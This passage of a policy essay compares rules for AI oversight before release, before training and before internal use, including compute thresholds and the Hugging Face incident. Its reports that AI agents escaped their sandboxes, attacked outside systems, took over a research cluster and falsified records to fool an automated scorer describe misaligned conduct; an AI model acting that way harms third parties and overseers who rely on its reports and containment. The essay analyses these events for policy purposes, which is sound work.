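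For this to happen, the lead would have to last. Competitors can hire the leader's staff, rediscover its methods or steal them, and Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's evidence implies that the information would help competitors catch up. The company would also have to turn its research ability into power over other people, which is hard to do on a large scale without selling, persuading or attacking, all of which outsiders might notice. But if the company was already eight or twelve months ahead when they noticed, it would still be in a strong position.

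Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reply that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't contradict their view.

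Their argument gives more reason to doubt a sudden transfer of economic power than to doubt that AI will speed up AI research. Hospitals, courts and ordinary businesses may take years to reorganise around a new model, but an AI company needs only its own researchers to adopt it, and they already have. A cyber attack doesn't depend on society adopting AI either. Slow institutions can even make it more dangerous for companies to speed up their research privately, since governments are among the organisations that would have to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues accept part of this, and call for institutional reform and more investment in society's resilience.

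### How the pace affects the choice of rule

If the pace of AI research has doubled and is still rising, requiring approval only for releases would let developers keep using unreleased models to speed up research. A government that wanted to slow this feedback loop would have to control either the use of models for research or the training runs that produce them. It would also have to act quickly, because a regulator that reviewed a developer once a year would face two years' worth of progress at the old pace in each review. Its permission would often apply to a model that staff had already replaced.

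If AI makes research 1.3 times as fast, a company working in private for four months would make only as much progress as it used to make in about five. Regular reports would keep officials reasonably well informed, and it would be difficult to justify making research projects wait for permission because of this speedup alone. If AI doesn't speed up research at all, the argument for requiring approval for internal use has to rest on the risks of escape, theft and misuse, which don't depend on a faster pace.

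The evidence best supports a real but uncertain acceleration at Anthropic. It does not prove that the acceleration will compound or that every developer shares it. A legislature could pass a rule that becomes stricter when acceleration passes a set level, as Anthropic's own policy does. But Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether the company had passed that level, even though both had access to the same private report, and a government would usually know less than either. Developers would also keep advancing while officials waited for certainty. If officials took six months to confirm that a developer's pace had doubled, the developer would have made as much progress in that time as previously took a year.

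## What today's rules require before a model is released

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get official permission before training a model or using it internally. Existing rules cover some activity before release, mostly by requiring companies to describe their precautions and send summaries to officials. The rules differ in whether they cover training, whether they cover internal use, and what officials can do if they object.

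### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet them. Kwon and Casper explain that signatories must assess and reduce large-scale risks throughout a model's life, including during development before any sale. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the size threshold for the strictest duties. The developer may learn this before training ends, but it doesn't have to pause the run while the Commission reads the notice.

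The argument that the Act covers internal use is less direct. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and according to one of its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, a model built into such a system should count as placed on the market. A company that connects a model to its code and tools has usually built such a system. Kwon and Casper therefore think the Act would cover most models that staff use for real work, and that its exemption for scientific research is too narrow to exempt a company speeding up its own commercial development. They also note that nobody has tested these boundaries. A developer could dispute this reading because recitals guide judges but don't bind them.

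Nobody can refuse permission in advance. The Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model only once it is on the market. Signatories of the Code set their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could use this freedom to treat internal use as safer and take weaker precautions there.

### California, New York and Illinois

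Three American states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in early July with SB 315, which had passed the state House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

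All three mainly bind the largest developers. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the dangers of internal use, including a model evading oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Every three months, the company must send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of internal use. Illinois also requires regular summaries, sent to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

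A company must publish a report on each new model only when it gives outsiders access. Under California's definitions, which the legal research service Counsel Stack reproduces, sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so it does not trigger this duty.

New York comes closest to regulating the start of a training run. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the text gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting it. The filing duty applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000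 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed. That penalty by itself would hardly deter companies of this size. However, the state office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could learn much more about internal models without a new statute.

Illinois added an annual audit by an independent outsider, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first such requirement in any state. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law but cannot approve or block a model. Audits do not begin until 2028. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's law has the same ceilings.

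New York's law can also penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, for example by skipping tests it promised to run before staff use a new model. This is the closest the state laws come to setting conditions that must be met before internal use, but the company chooses the conditions. It can also change them later, provided it publishes the change and a justification within thirty days.

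### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

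A developer may ask for a ruling on a model that is still under development, so the framework can cover training if the company volunteers. The order does not mention internal use. It counts the review period back from the planned release date, and a model that the company never plans to release has no such date. Covino and colleagues proposed closing this gap by applying the framework when a company first deploys a model internally. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the framework could miss risks if major developers declined to join, if officials defined the covered models narrowly, or if the review was too short.

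No official can formally refuse a release, because the order disclaims any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Yet ten days after signing it, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and it later asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questioned how voluntary a review could be under the threat of such action. Two think tanks with very different politics described the result as de facto approval: the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026) in June, and later the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). They have a good case about release, but both episodes concerned who outside the company could use a model. Neither stopped a developer from training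 a model or using it internally.

The administration had finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but kept the contents secret. On 13 October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The White House had unveiled a further executive order and an accord with industry on 29 September. At that event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

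### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, targets dangers that can arise before release. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems for signs that they might deceive their operators or escape human control. A company would have to take part once it took steps to begin a training run, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. But the bill would bar a company that refused only from deployment, which it defines as giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody.

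The bill would fine a developer that refused to take part at least $1 million a day, whether or not it released anything. The penalty could therefore apply to developers that keep their systems inside the company, though Kwon and Casper infer that the bill could not be enforced against such systems. They make a stronger practical objection, that the department might not know which developers to ask.

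Under the bill, a developer that took part in the testing could lawfully release a model that did badly on every test, so the bill would not create approval in the strict sense, even for releases. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The testing would provide evidence for a later Congress to use in deciding whether to create an approval system.

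| Rule | Does it cover training? | Does it cover internal use? | Can an official refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, through risk assessment during development | Probably, once the model is part of a working system | Not in advance; the Commission can act against models on the market |
| California SB 53 | Indirectly, through the company's published framework | Yes, through the framework and quarterly summaries | No |
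| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes, but the developer only has to file a statement | Yes, as in California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Indirectly, through the framework | Yes, through summaries, with audits from 2028 | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Only if the developer volunteers | The order does not mention it | Not under the order itself |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Yes, through compulsory participation in testing | Yes, through the same duty | Only if the developer has not taken part, and only for release |

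### Three gaps

In a review finished in January 2026, Kwon and Casper found three weaknesses that recur across these rules. One is unclear scope. The California and New York statutes, for example, use the word "extensively" without defining it. Ten researchers might use a new model all day, or a single automated system might use it to launch hundreds of experiments overnight. The company decides which of these counts as extensive, and therefore when its own review is due.

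Another weakness is that the rules call for assessing a system at one moment, but the company keeps changing it. The EU's Code handles this better than a fixed date would, because it requires an updated report when a model's abilities change materially, for example through access to more tools or computing power. But the duty begins only when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety argument has been "materially undermined", and a developer that makes fifty small changes may never conclude that any one of them has done so. The American states rely on quarterly summaries instead, so each summary has to cover more changes as research speeds up.

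The remaining weakness is that only the company holds the information. California and New York require summaries of risk assessments but not the underlying test results, and in January neither state had a way to check whether a summary was accurate. The EU requires detailed reports on models that companies place on the market. Kwon and Casper think that for purely internal models, EU regulators would mostly see the company's general framework. This seems to conflict with their argument that many internal models legally count as placed on the market, since those models would then need detailed reports too.

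Illinois's audits fill part of the information gap, but an annual audit cannot keep up with a system that changes every week. Audits also may not fix a flaw in the summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company required to report only the assessments it makes, with no legal minimum standard for them, has a reason to make fewer or less thorough ones. They also object that some state laws restrict what officials may do with the summaries. A federal security agency that needs to know about a surprising advance in automated research might never see the report because it is held in a state office in Illinois.

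### Reporting the Hugging Face attack

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena compared the attack with each of the four categories in the law's definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

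Three of the categories require harm that did not occur. One covers death or bodily injury resulting from theft of a model's weights or tampering with them. Another covers death or bodily injury caused by loss of control. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The known damage was far below that scale, although the agents' behaviour closely matches the dangerous conduct listed in the definition, which includes cyber attacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control.

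The fourth category requires no injury or damage, but three conditions must all be met. The model must have used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, it must have done so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and the way it did so must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena considered the deception uncertain, thought the testing condition was arguably met, and found the increase in risk hardest to establish.

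They were writing in July, before OpenAI and METR published their investigations, and the argument that OpenAI had a duty to report has since become somewhat stronger. METR found that some agents had experimented with falsifying records of their actions, though the experiments it saw targeted an automated scorer and not OpenAI's staff. The agents' later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster is relevant to the risk because a model that controls its developer's computers is harder to stop. OpenAI could still reply that none of this came close to mass casualties, and the statute does not specify how much the risk must rise. On the published facts, OpenAI probably did not have to report, but a court could disagree.

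The law's exclusion for tests applies only to the fourth category, and only to deception that the test was designed to elicit. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, overstates this exclusion when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. If someone had died because OpenAI lost control of a model during the test, the company would have had to report it.

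Even a compulsory report would have told the public little. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a deadline counted from then would have fallen in early August. The report would have gone to a state office, and Arnold and Llerena note that the law requires little more than a date and a brief summary. OpenAI's voluntary announcement on 21 July was earlier and fuller. New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours in 2027, but their laws use the same four categories and would probably not cover a similar attack.

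The problem is more with the definition than with reporting itself. The EU's Code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model, and that description fits the Hugging Face attack much better. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar rule for American law. It would require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or expose a security failure, and the deadlines would give them enough time to deal with the emergency first.

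### The clearance of GPT-5.6

Events that same month were a rough test of a rule that applies only at release. In late June the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations while officials considered security concerns. On 8 July the government cleared the model for broad launch. That day, agents in OpenAI's cyber tests regained access to the internet. By 9 July, agents running on a more capable model, which OpenAI never meant to release, had escaped their sandboxes, and on 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face.

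For about two weeks, officials were occupied with a product launch while the more serious danger was developing in a test that needed nobody's permission. A different decision about GPT-5.6 would not have removed that danger, because OpenAI could have tested the model alongside the research model without launching it. The dates were close by coincidence, but a release review would not have covered the research model at any time.

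The clearance may well have been correct. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products. An official could therefore have judged the product safe enough for customers on the same day that the model was out of control in a laboratory.

The American process was also a weak version of release approval, since it rested on an informal request. A statute could require a developer to disclose, before any release, every unauthorised action its models had taken in testing. Under such a law, an official who saw all the warnings since May together might have asked why OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests the day before the clearance. OpenAI might not have assembled the full record, because its managers did not know everything their colleagues had seen. With that record, the official could have delayed GPT-5.6 until the tests stopped, and OpenAI would have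 had a strong commercial reason to comply. The threat of a delay would have little effect on a developer with no product waiting for release.

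## Approval before a large training run

A law requiring permission before large training runs could cover models that companies never plan to release, since they have to train those too. Under such a law, officials might have had to decide whether to allow training of the research model that attacked Hugging Face. But they would have had to decide before anyone could test the model.

### From forecast to final report

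The main proposals leave much of the procedure to a future agency, but the order of the steps is fairly clear. The developer first estimates how much computation the planned run will use. It can do this quite accurately because, by the time it is ready to train, it has chosen the model's size, gathered the data and reserved the chips. If the estimate is above the compute threshold, the developer must apply for approval.

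ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* that the main document in the application be a risk plan. Applicants would explain how they will manage the risks of developing and deploying the model. The plan would have to include procedures for shutting down a system that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous. The supporting evidence would come from tests of the company's previous model, small trial runs that use the new methods, an inspection of the data centre, and the company's record of incidents.

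The agency could refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Most conditions would concern the model's surroundings, because officials can check those in advance. They might require the company to cut the training cluster off from the internet, restrict who can copy the weights, and run monitors on every job. OpenAI had left its monitors off during the cyber tests in July. A permit could also cap the total computation, so a developer who wanted to train for longer would have to apply again.

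During training, engineers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and can test each one. Suppose a permit required tests at 10^25 FLOP and at each doubling after that. A run heading for 10^26 would have tests at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25. If a checkpoint showed an ability that the permit named as dangerous, the developer would have to stop and apply again. Early checkpoints can be falsely reassuring, though, because a model that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning may fail at a long task that it will later do easily.

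At the end of the training run, the developer would report the computation it actually used, the test results and any incidents. Officials would then have their first evidence about the model itself.

### What the proposals ask for

ControlAI would require a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, the same figure the EU uses for its strictest duties. An independent agency, funded by fees from the companies it regulates, would issue the licences. It would also license large data centres and applications that developers build on licensed models. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut a model down. ControlAI doesn't specify a fine or a prison term for training without a licence.

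The proposal also prohibits certain abilities and activities even below the threshold, including AI systems improving or developing other AI systems. Claude already collaborates on most of Anthropic's measured research and development, so a regulator that applied this prohibition literally would ban the way frontier developers now work, even if they held licences.

In a 2025 paper on computing power and AI governance, the policy researcher Haydn Belfield made the more limited suggestion that governments already using compute thresholds could require a risk assessment and approval before frontier training runs. This would add an approval step to existing rules without prohibiting any particular AI ability.

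The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. Sanders's earlier draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), targeted a stage before training. It would have stopped construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

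### Ban, pause and permits

Journalists have variously described the Sanders–Casar bill as a ban, a pause and a permit system. It contains all three, but they apply to different AI systems at different times.

The ban is permanent. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it covers any system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause is temporary and covers work on "advanced" systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained using at least 10^25 operations. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

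Two accounts of the bill describe different phases of the same scheme. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, concentrates on the charters and therefore calls the bill, in effect, a permitting process. The sponsors' short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which predates the bill's introduction, emphasises the pause and mentions only "model review processes" for what comes later.

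It is less clear that the government would approve each training run. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also reports that approval would come before deployment. On these accounts, a company with a charter might be able to start a run once it had filed its plan, unless the department's rules prevented this. In that case, the permanent system would combine a licence for the developer with approval of each release. The department would still have strong control over training through the charter, and Wilkins reports that the head of the department would get complete access to companies' digital and physical infrastructure.

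The bill would also prohibit systems with certain characteristics, which would limit what the department could permit. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that quotes the text, the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and the prohibition covers internal deployment. The list includes the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers. According to Roll Call, it also includes deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and a system's ability to modify its own functions.

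Reason argues that the bill would therefore outlaw models that companies already use, and notes that the sponsors themselves said today's models can hack and can automate research. The claim about research is open to dispute, since Anthropic found that Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but the claim about hacking is much harder to dispute after the incidents of July. Read literally, the bill would mean the department could lawfully approve few frontier models. The sponsors' summary suggests a way around this, because the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. However, it is unclear whether developers can reliably remove an ability such as hacking from a model that is good at programming.

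The penalties make this uncertainty more serious. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Wilkins also reports ten-year bans on working in the industry. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A developer can't be sure which abilities a run will produce, so a prosecutor might argue that starting the run was reckless. A rule that punished developers for training without a charter would be easier to obey, because they would know before they started whether they had one.

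| Proposal | Trigger | What the developer must provide | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's training licence | 10^25 FLOP | A risk plan with shutdown procedures | Shutdown order; no fine or prison term specified |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, after the pause | 10^25 operations, which the department can change | A plan before development, and access to infrastructure | Up to 20 years in prison, industry bans, "corporate death penalty" |
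| Risk Evaluation Act, for comparison | 10^26 operations | Code, weights and data for government testing | At least $1 million a day |

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won a majority in November, but the bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. The bill has also divided people who favour regulation. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, still wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone.

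### Counting the computation

Engineers estimate the computation in pretraining with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the computation in FLOP. N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for each piece of text; many current models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training data. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each active weight, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about another 4, for a total of about 6 FLOP per active weight per token.

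Take a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters and 3 × 10^13 tokens of data:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This run would pass ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 a little over a quarter of the way through, but it is only about a third of 10^26. Now suppose the developer spends another 7 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.06 × 10^26, just above the higher threshold. Whether the developer needs permission under a 10^26 rule depends on what the law counts as one run:

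| What the rule counts | FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Each stage as a separate run | 7 × 10^25 for the larger stage | No |
| Both stages, without the computation spent generating attempts | 8.85 × 10^25 | No |
| Both stages in full | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes |

The figure of 8.85 × 10^25 FLOP includes the computation the model uses to generate attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. Generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active weight per token, and learning from it takes about 6. If the model learns once from every attempt, generation takes up a quarter of the reinforcement learning computation, or 1.75 × 10^25 FLOP in this example. A developer could argue that generating text is use of the model and not training, and leaving it out would bring the total back under the threshold.

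A developer that planned both pretraining and reinforcement learning from the start would have to apply before pretraining. If it decided on reinforcement learning only after seeing the pretrained model, and the rule took effect when total training compute passed 10^26 operations, it would need permission about 91% of the way through reinforcement learning, when most of what officials wanted to review would already exist.

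California's SB 53 avoids much of this trouble. It counts the original run together with later reinforcement learning and other material changes, and it includes computation that the developer intends to use. A prior approval law could borrow that definition, but it would still have to address separate models built from the same pretrained model. If a company trained two such models, with 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning apiece, each model's total would be 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The company would have used 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP altogether, but neither model would exceed the threshold.

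If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, these distinctions would not matter in the example, because pretraining alone would require a licence. But many more developers would have to apply. Epoch AI counted more than 30 published models trained with over 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025.

### Weaknesses of a compute threshold

Training computation is a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. Developers can forecast some things well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used trial models, trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation, to predict how accurately GPT-4 would guess the next token. But officials can't tell from such a forecast whether a model will be able to find unknown security flaws, and they can learn even less from it about how the model will behave. OpenAI's agents learned to probe outside systems partly because training had rewarded it, and a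 run with better-designed rewards could have used the same amount of computation.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to identify the runs that deserve a closer look. That is a good answer to who should apply, but it doesn't help the official decide whether to approve a run. The official could assume that the new model will be able to do at least what the previous one could, and rely on tests at checkpoints during training to catch any further capabilities.

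Developers can also make a model more capable after the approved run. If they do so with more training, the law can count the added computation toward the total and require a new application when the total passes the next limit. Computation at the time of use is much harder to account for. The example model needs about 4 × 10^11 FLOP to write one token, so a thousand agents that each wrote a million tokens while working together on a problem would use 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/250,000 of the 10^26 threshold. Yet a thousand agents sharing what they find may manage an attack that one agent could not. No plausible training threshold would cover this, so a government worried about it would have to regulate how companies use their models.

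As training methods improve, runs below any fixed compute threshold can produce more capable models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP could match a run of 10^26 FLOP from about 27 months earlier. Progress may now be faster. Cotra infers that methods at Anthropic are improving two to three times as fast as before. If the rate estimated by Ho and colleagues increased by the same factor, the 27 months would shrink to between 9 and 13.

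Small developers may catch up more slowly than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains it could explain came from changes that help large runs far more than small ones. The averages may therefore be a better guide to what a leading company can do with a tenth of its chips than to what a university can do with a few hundred.

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold over time, but the proposals differ on who should do it. ControlAI would leave it to the expert board, and the Sanders–Casar bill would let the head of the new department adjust the definition. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Secretary propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills. Requiring approval protects developers from an official who wants to expand the agency's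 reach, but Congress could easily take longer than the eight months in which the required computation halves.

A falling threshold also covers more and more developers. If it halved every eight months, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in about four and a half years. A hundred chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, could finish a run of that size in about four months. The agency would then be licensing universities and small companies, unless it exempted them. Lowering the threshold makes sense if the aim is to control a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the aim is to watch the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as the leading developers use more computation, so a single threshold cannot serve both aims for long.

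Developers could also stay below the compute threshold by splitting up a training run. A company might stop a run just short of the threshold, declare the model finished, and start a "new" run from the same weights. Lawmakers can address this by having a model's total include the computation used to train every earlier model it was built from.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to catch. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^10 active parameters on 5 × 10^12 tokens written by the example model. Generating the text takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training on it takes 6 × 10^23. A recital in the EU's AI Act says the count should include compute used to make synthetic data, but even then the total is only 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, far below any of the thresholds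 above. To catch the small model, the law would have to count the large model's training compute too, and a developer that distilled a competitor's model might not know that figure.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 instead covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This rule would not have covered the distillation in the example, which would cost about $1.4 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each chip if the chips ran at full speed. But the large model must be trained first, and if its developer needed a licence, the government could require protection against large-scale copying as a condition. This condition would not cover large models from abroad or any whose weights are already public.

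### Regulating the developer

Many of these problems come from trying to define a run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the company instead. A law might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. It would apply to the company's practices as a whole, including security, testing and internal use, and nobody would have to decide whether two stages of training counted as one run.

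Overseeing the whole developer suits the way frontier developers work. They train many models, branch them, retrain them and use them to improve one another, and the dangers depend heavily on the whole organisation's habits. An examiner who knew OpenAI well might have noticed that the warnings from May were not reaching the managers who handled the crash in July, but an official reading an application for a single run probably would not have.

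A spending threshold would cover a large company that spends heavily on harmless products and miss a small one that distils a dangerous model for $1.4 million. Companies could also divide their work among subsidiaries to stay under it, though the law could count spending across a corporate group. Missing the small developer is the more serious error. A government could address it by testing both company spending and the size of the run, so that the largest companies would be under continuous supervision and anyone else would need permission only for an unusually large run.

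Rules that regulate the developer can vary in strictness. They could require a company to publish its safety practices, as California does, or to hold a licence before it trains anything, which would resemble the Sanders–Casar charter. Under such a licence, the government would not decide separately on an unusually risky run unless the licence required a new application in certain cases, for example when a company planned to use ten times as much computation as in any earlier run.

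### The case for deciding before training

The strongest argument for requiring approval before training is that the dangerous model does not exist yet. If the government refuses a run, there are no weights to steal, no agents to contain and no new model to speed up the next round of research. Every later control depends on containing a model that has already been built.

Officials can also refuse more easily before training starts, because the developer has not yet paid for the run and can still change its plans. Once the model is finished, staff, investors and customers may be waiting for it. Officials will then find it harder to refuse, and the company will have stronger reasons to use the model internally while it argues with them.

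Sanders and Casar add that companies' own promises are not enough. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, points out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful about it. The accusation is unfair to OpenAI, which had suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, although OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart.

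The evidence is weakest when refusal would achieve most. To refuse OpenAI's run before the first warning signs appeared, an official would have needed to believe that larger runs in general were too dangerous, and anyone who believes that has reason to want a pause for everybody rather than case-by-case approval. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take that position in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes an agreement that would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe applications available.

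For a government that does not go that far, the main value of approval before training would come from the conditions it could attach. Officials could also learn something from the previous model if the next one was not very different, though the previous model would be a worse guide if research sped up.

It is already too late to address some dangers before training. Models that can break into well-protected companies were in use by the summer of 2026, and no decision about future training runs would affect what developers do with those models.

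## Approval before a developer uses its own model

If a government required approval for internal use, officials could test the model before deciding, which they cannot do when approving a training run. They could also reverse an approval more easily, because a company can take a model away from its staff. But a refusal would achieve less than a refusal before training, because the weights would already exist and researchers would probably go on testing the model in its sandbox.

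Deciding when a company should have to seek approval is also hard. A public launch has a date by which the company settles on a version to sell, but internal use has no comparable starting point. Kwon and Casper trace the problem to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing something before anyone uses it. Engineers can retrain an internal system, copy it into several variants or connect it to other systems whenever they like, without customers pushing them to keep a version stable. A law would therefore have to define which event counts as the launch.

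### Choosing the event

The law could require permission for the first use outside the team that trained the model. This rule is easy to explain but fits badly with how companies work. A team of 400 could train a model and use it for a year to write all its code without permission, while six engineers from another department would need permission to borrow it for an afternoon to fix a fault. The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had only a few users, and if they all belonged to the team that trained it, the rule would not have applied.

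A capability score would follow the danger more closely. The developer would need permission once its model passed a set score on tests of, for example, hacking or biology. But it can be unclear when a model has reached that point, as it was with Astra. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyber ability. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that it did. Under a law that applied only to confirmed cases, staff could have used Astra without permission for those two weeks. A law that applied to suspected cases would give companies a reason to test less thoroughly. OpenAI took precautions before it was certain. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company had since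 7 August been running its new monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

The model that attacked Hugging Face is a harder case. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, monitoring was off because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company won't know to apply for permission if it doesn't know the model has the ability that requires it. Perplexity, a simpler measure of how well a model predicts text, might help. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a proposal to use it alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Engineers can calculate perplexity throughout training, so they are less likely to overlook a sudden improvement, but it doesn't measure whether the model can break into a server.

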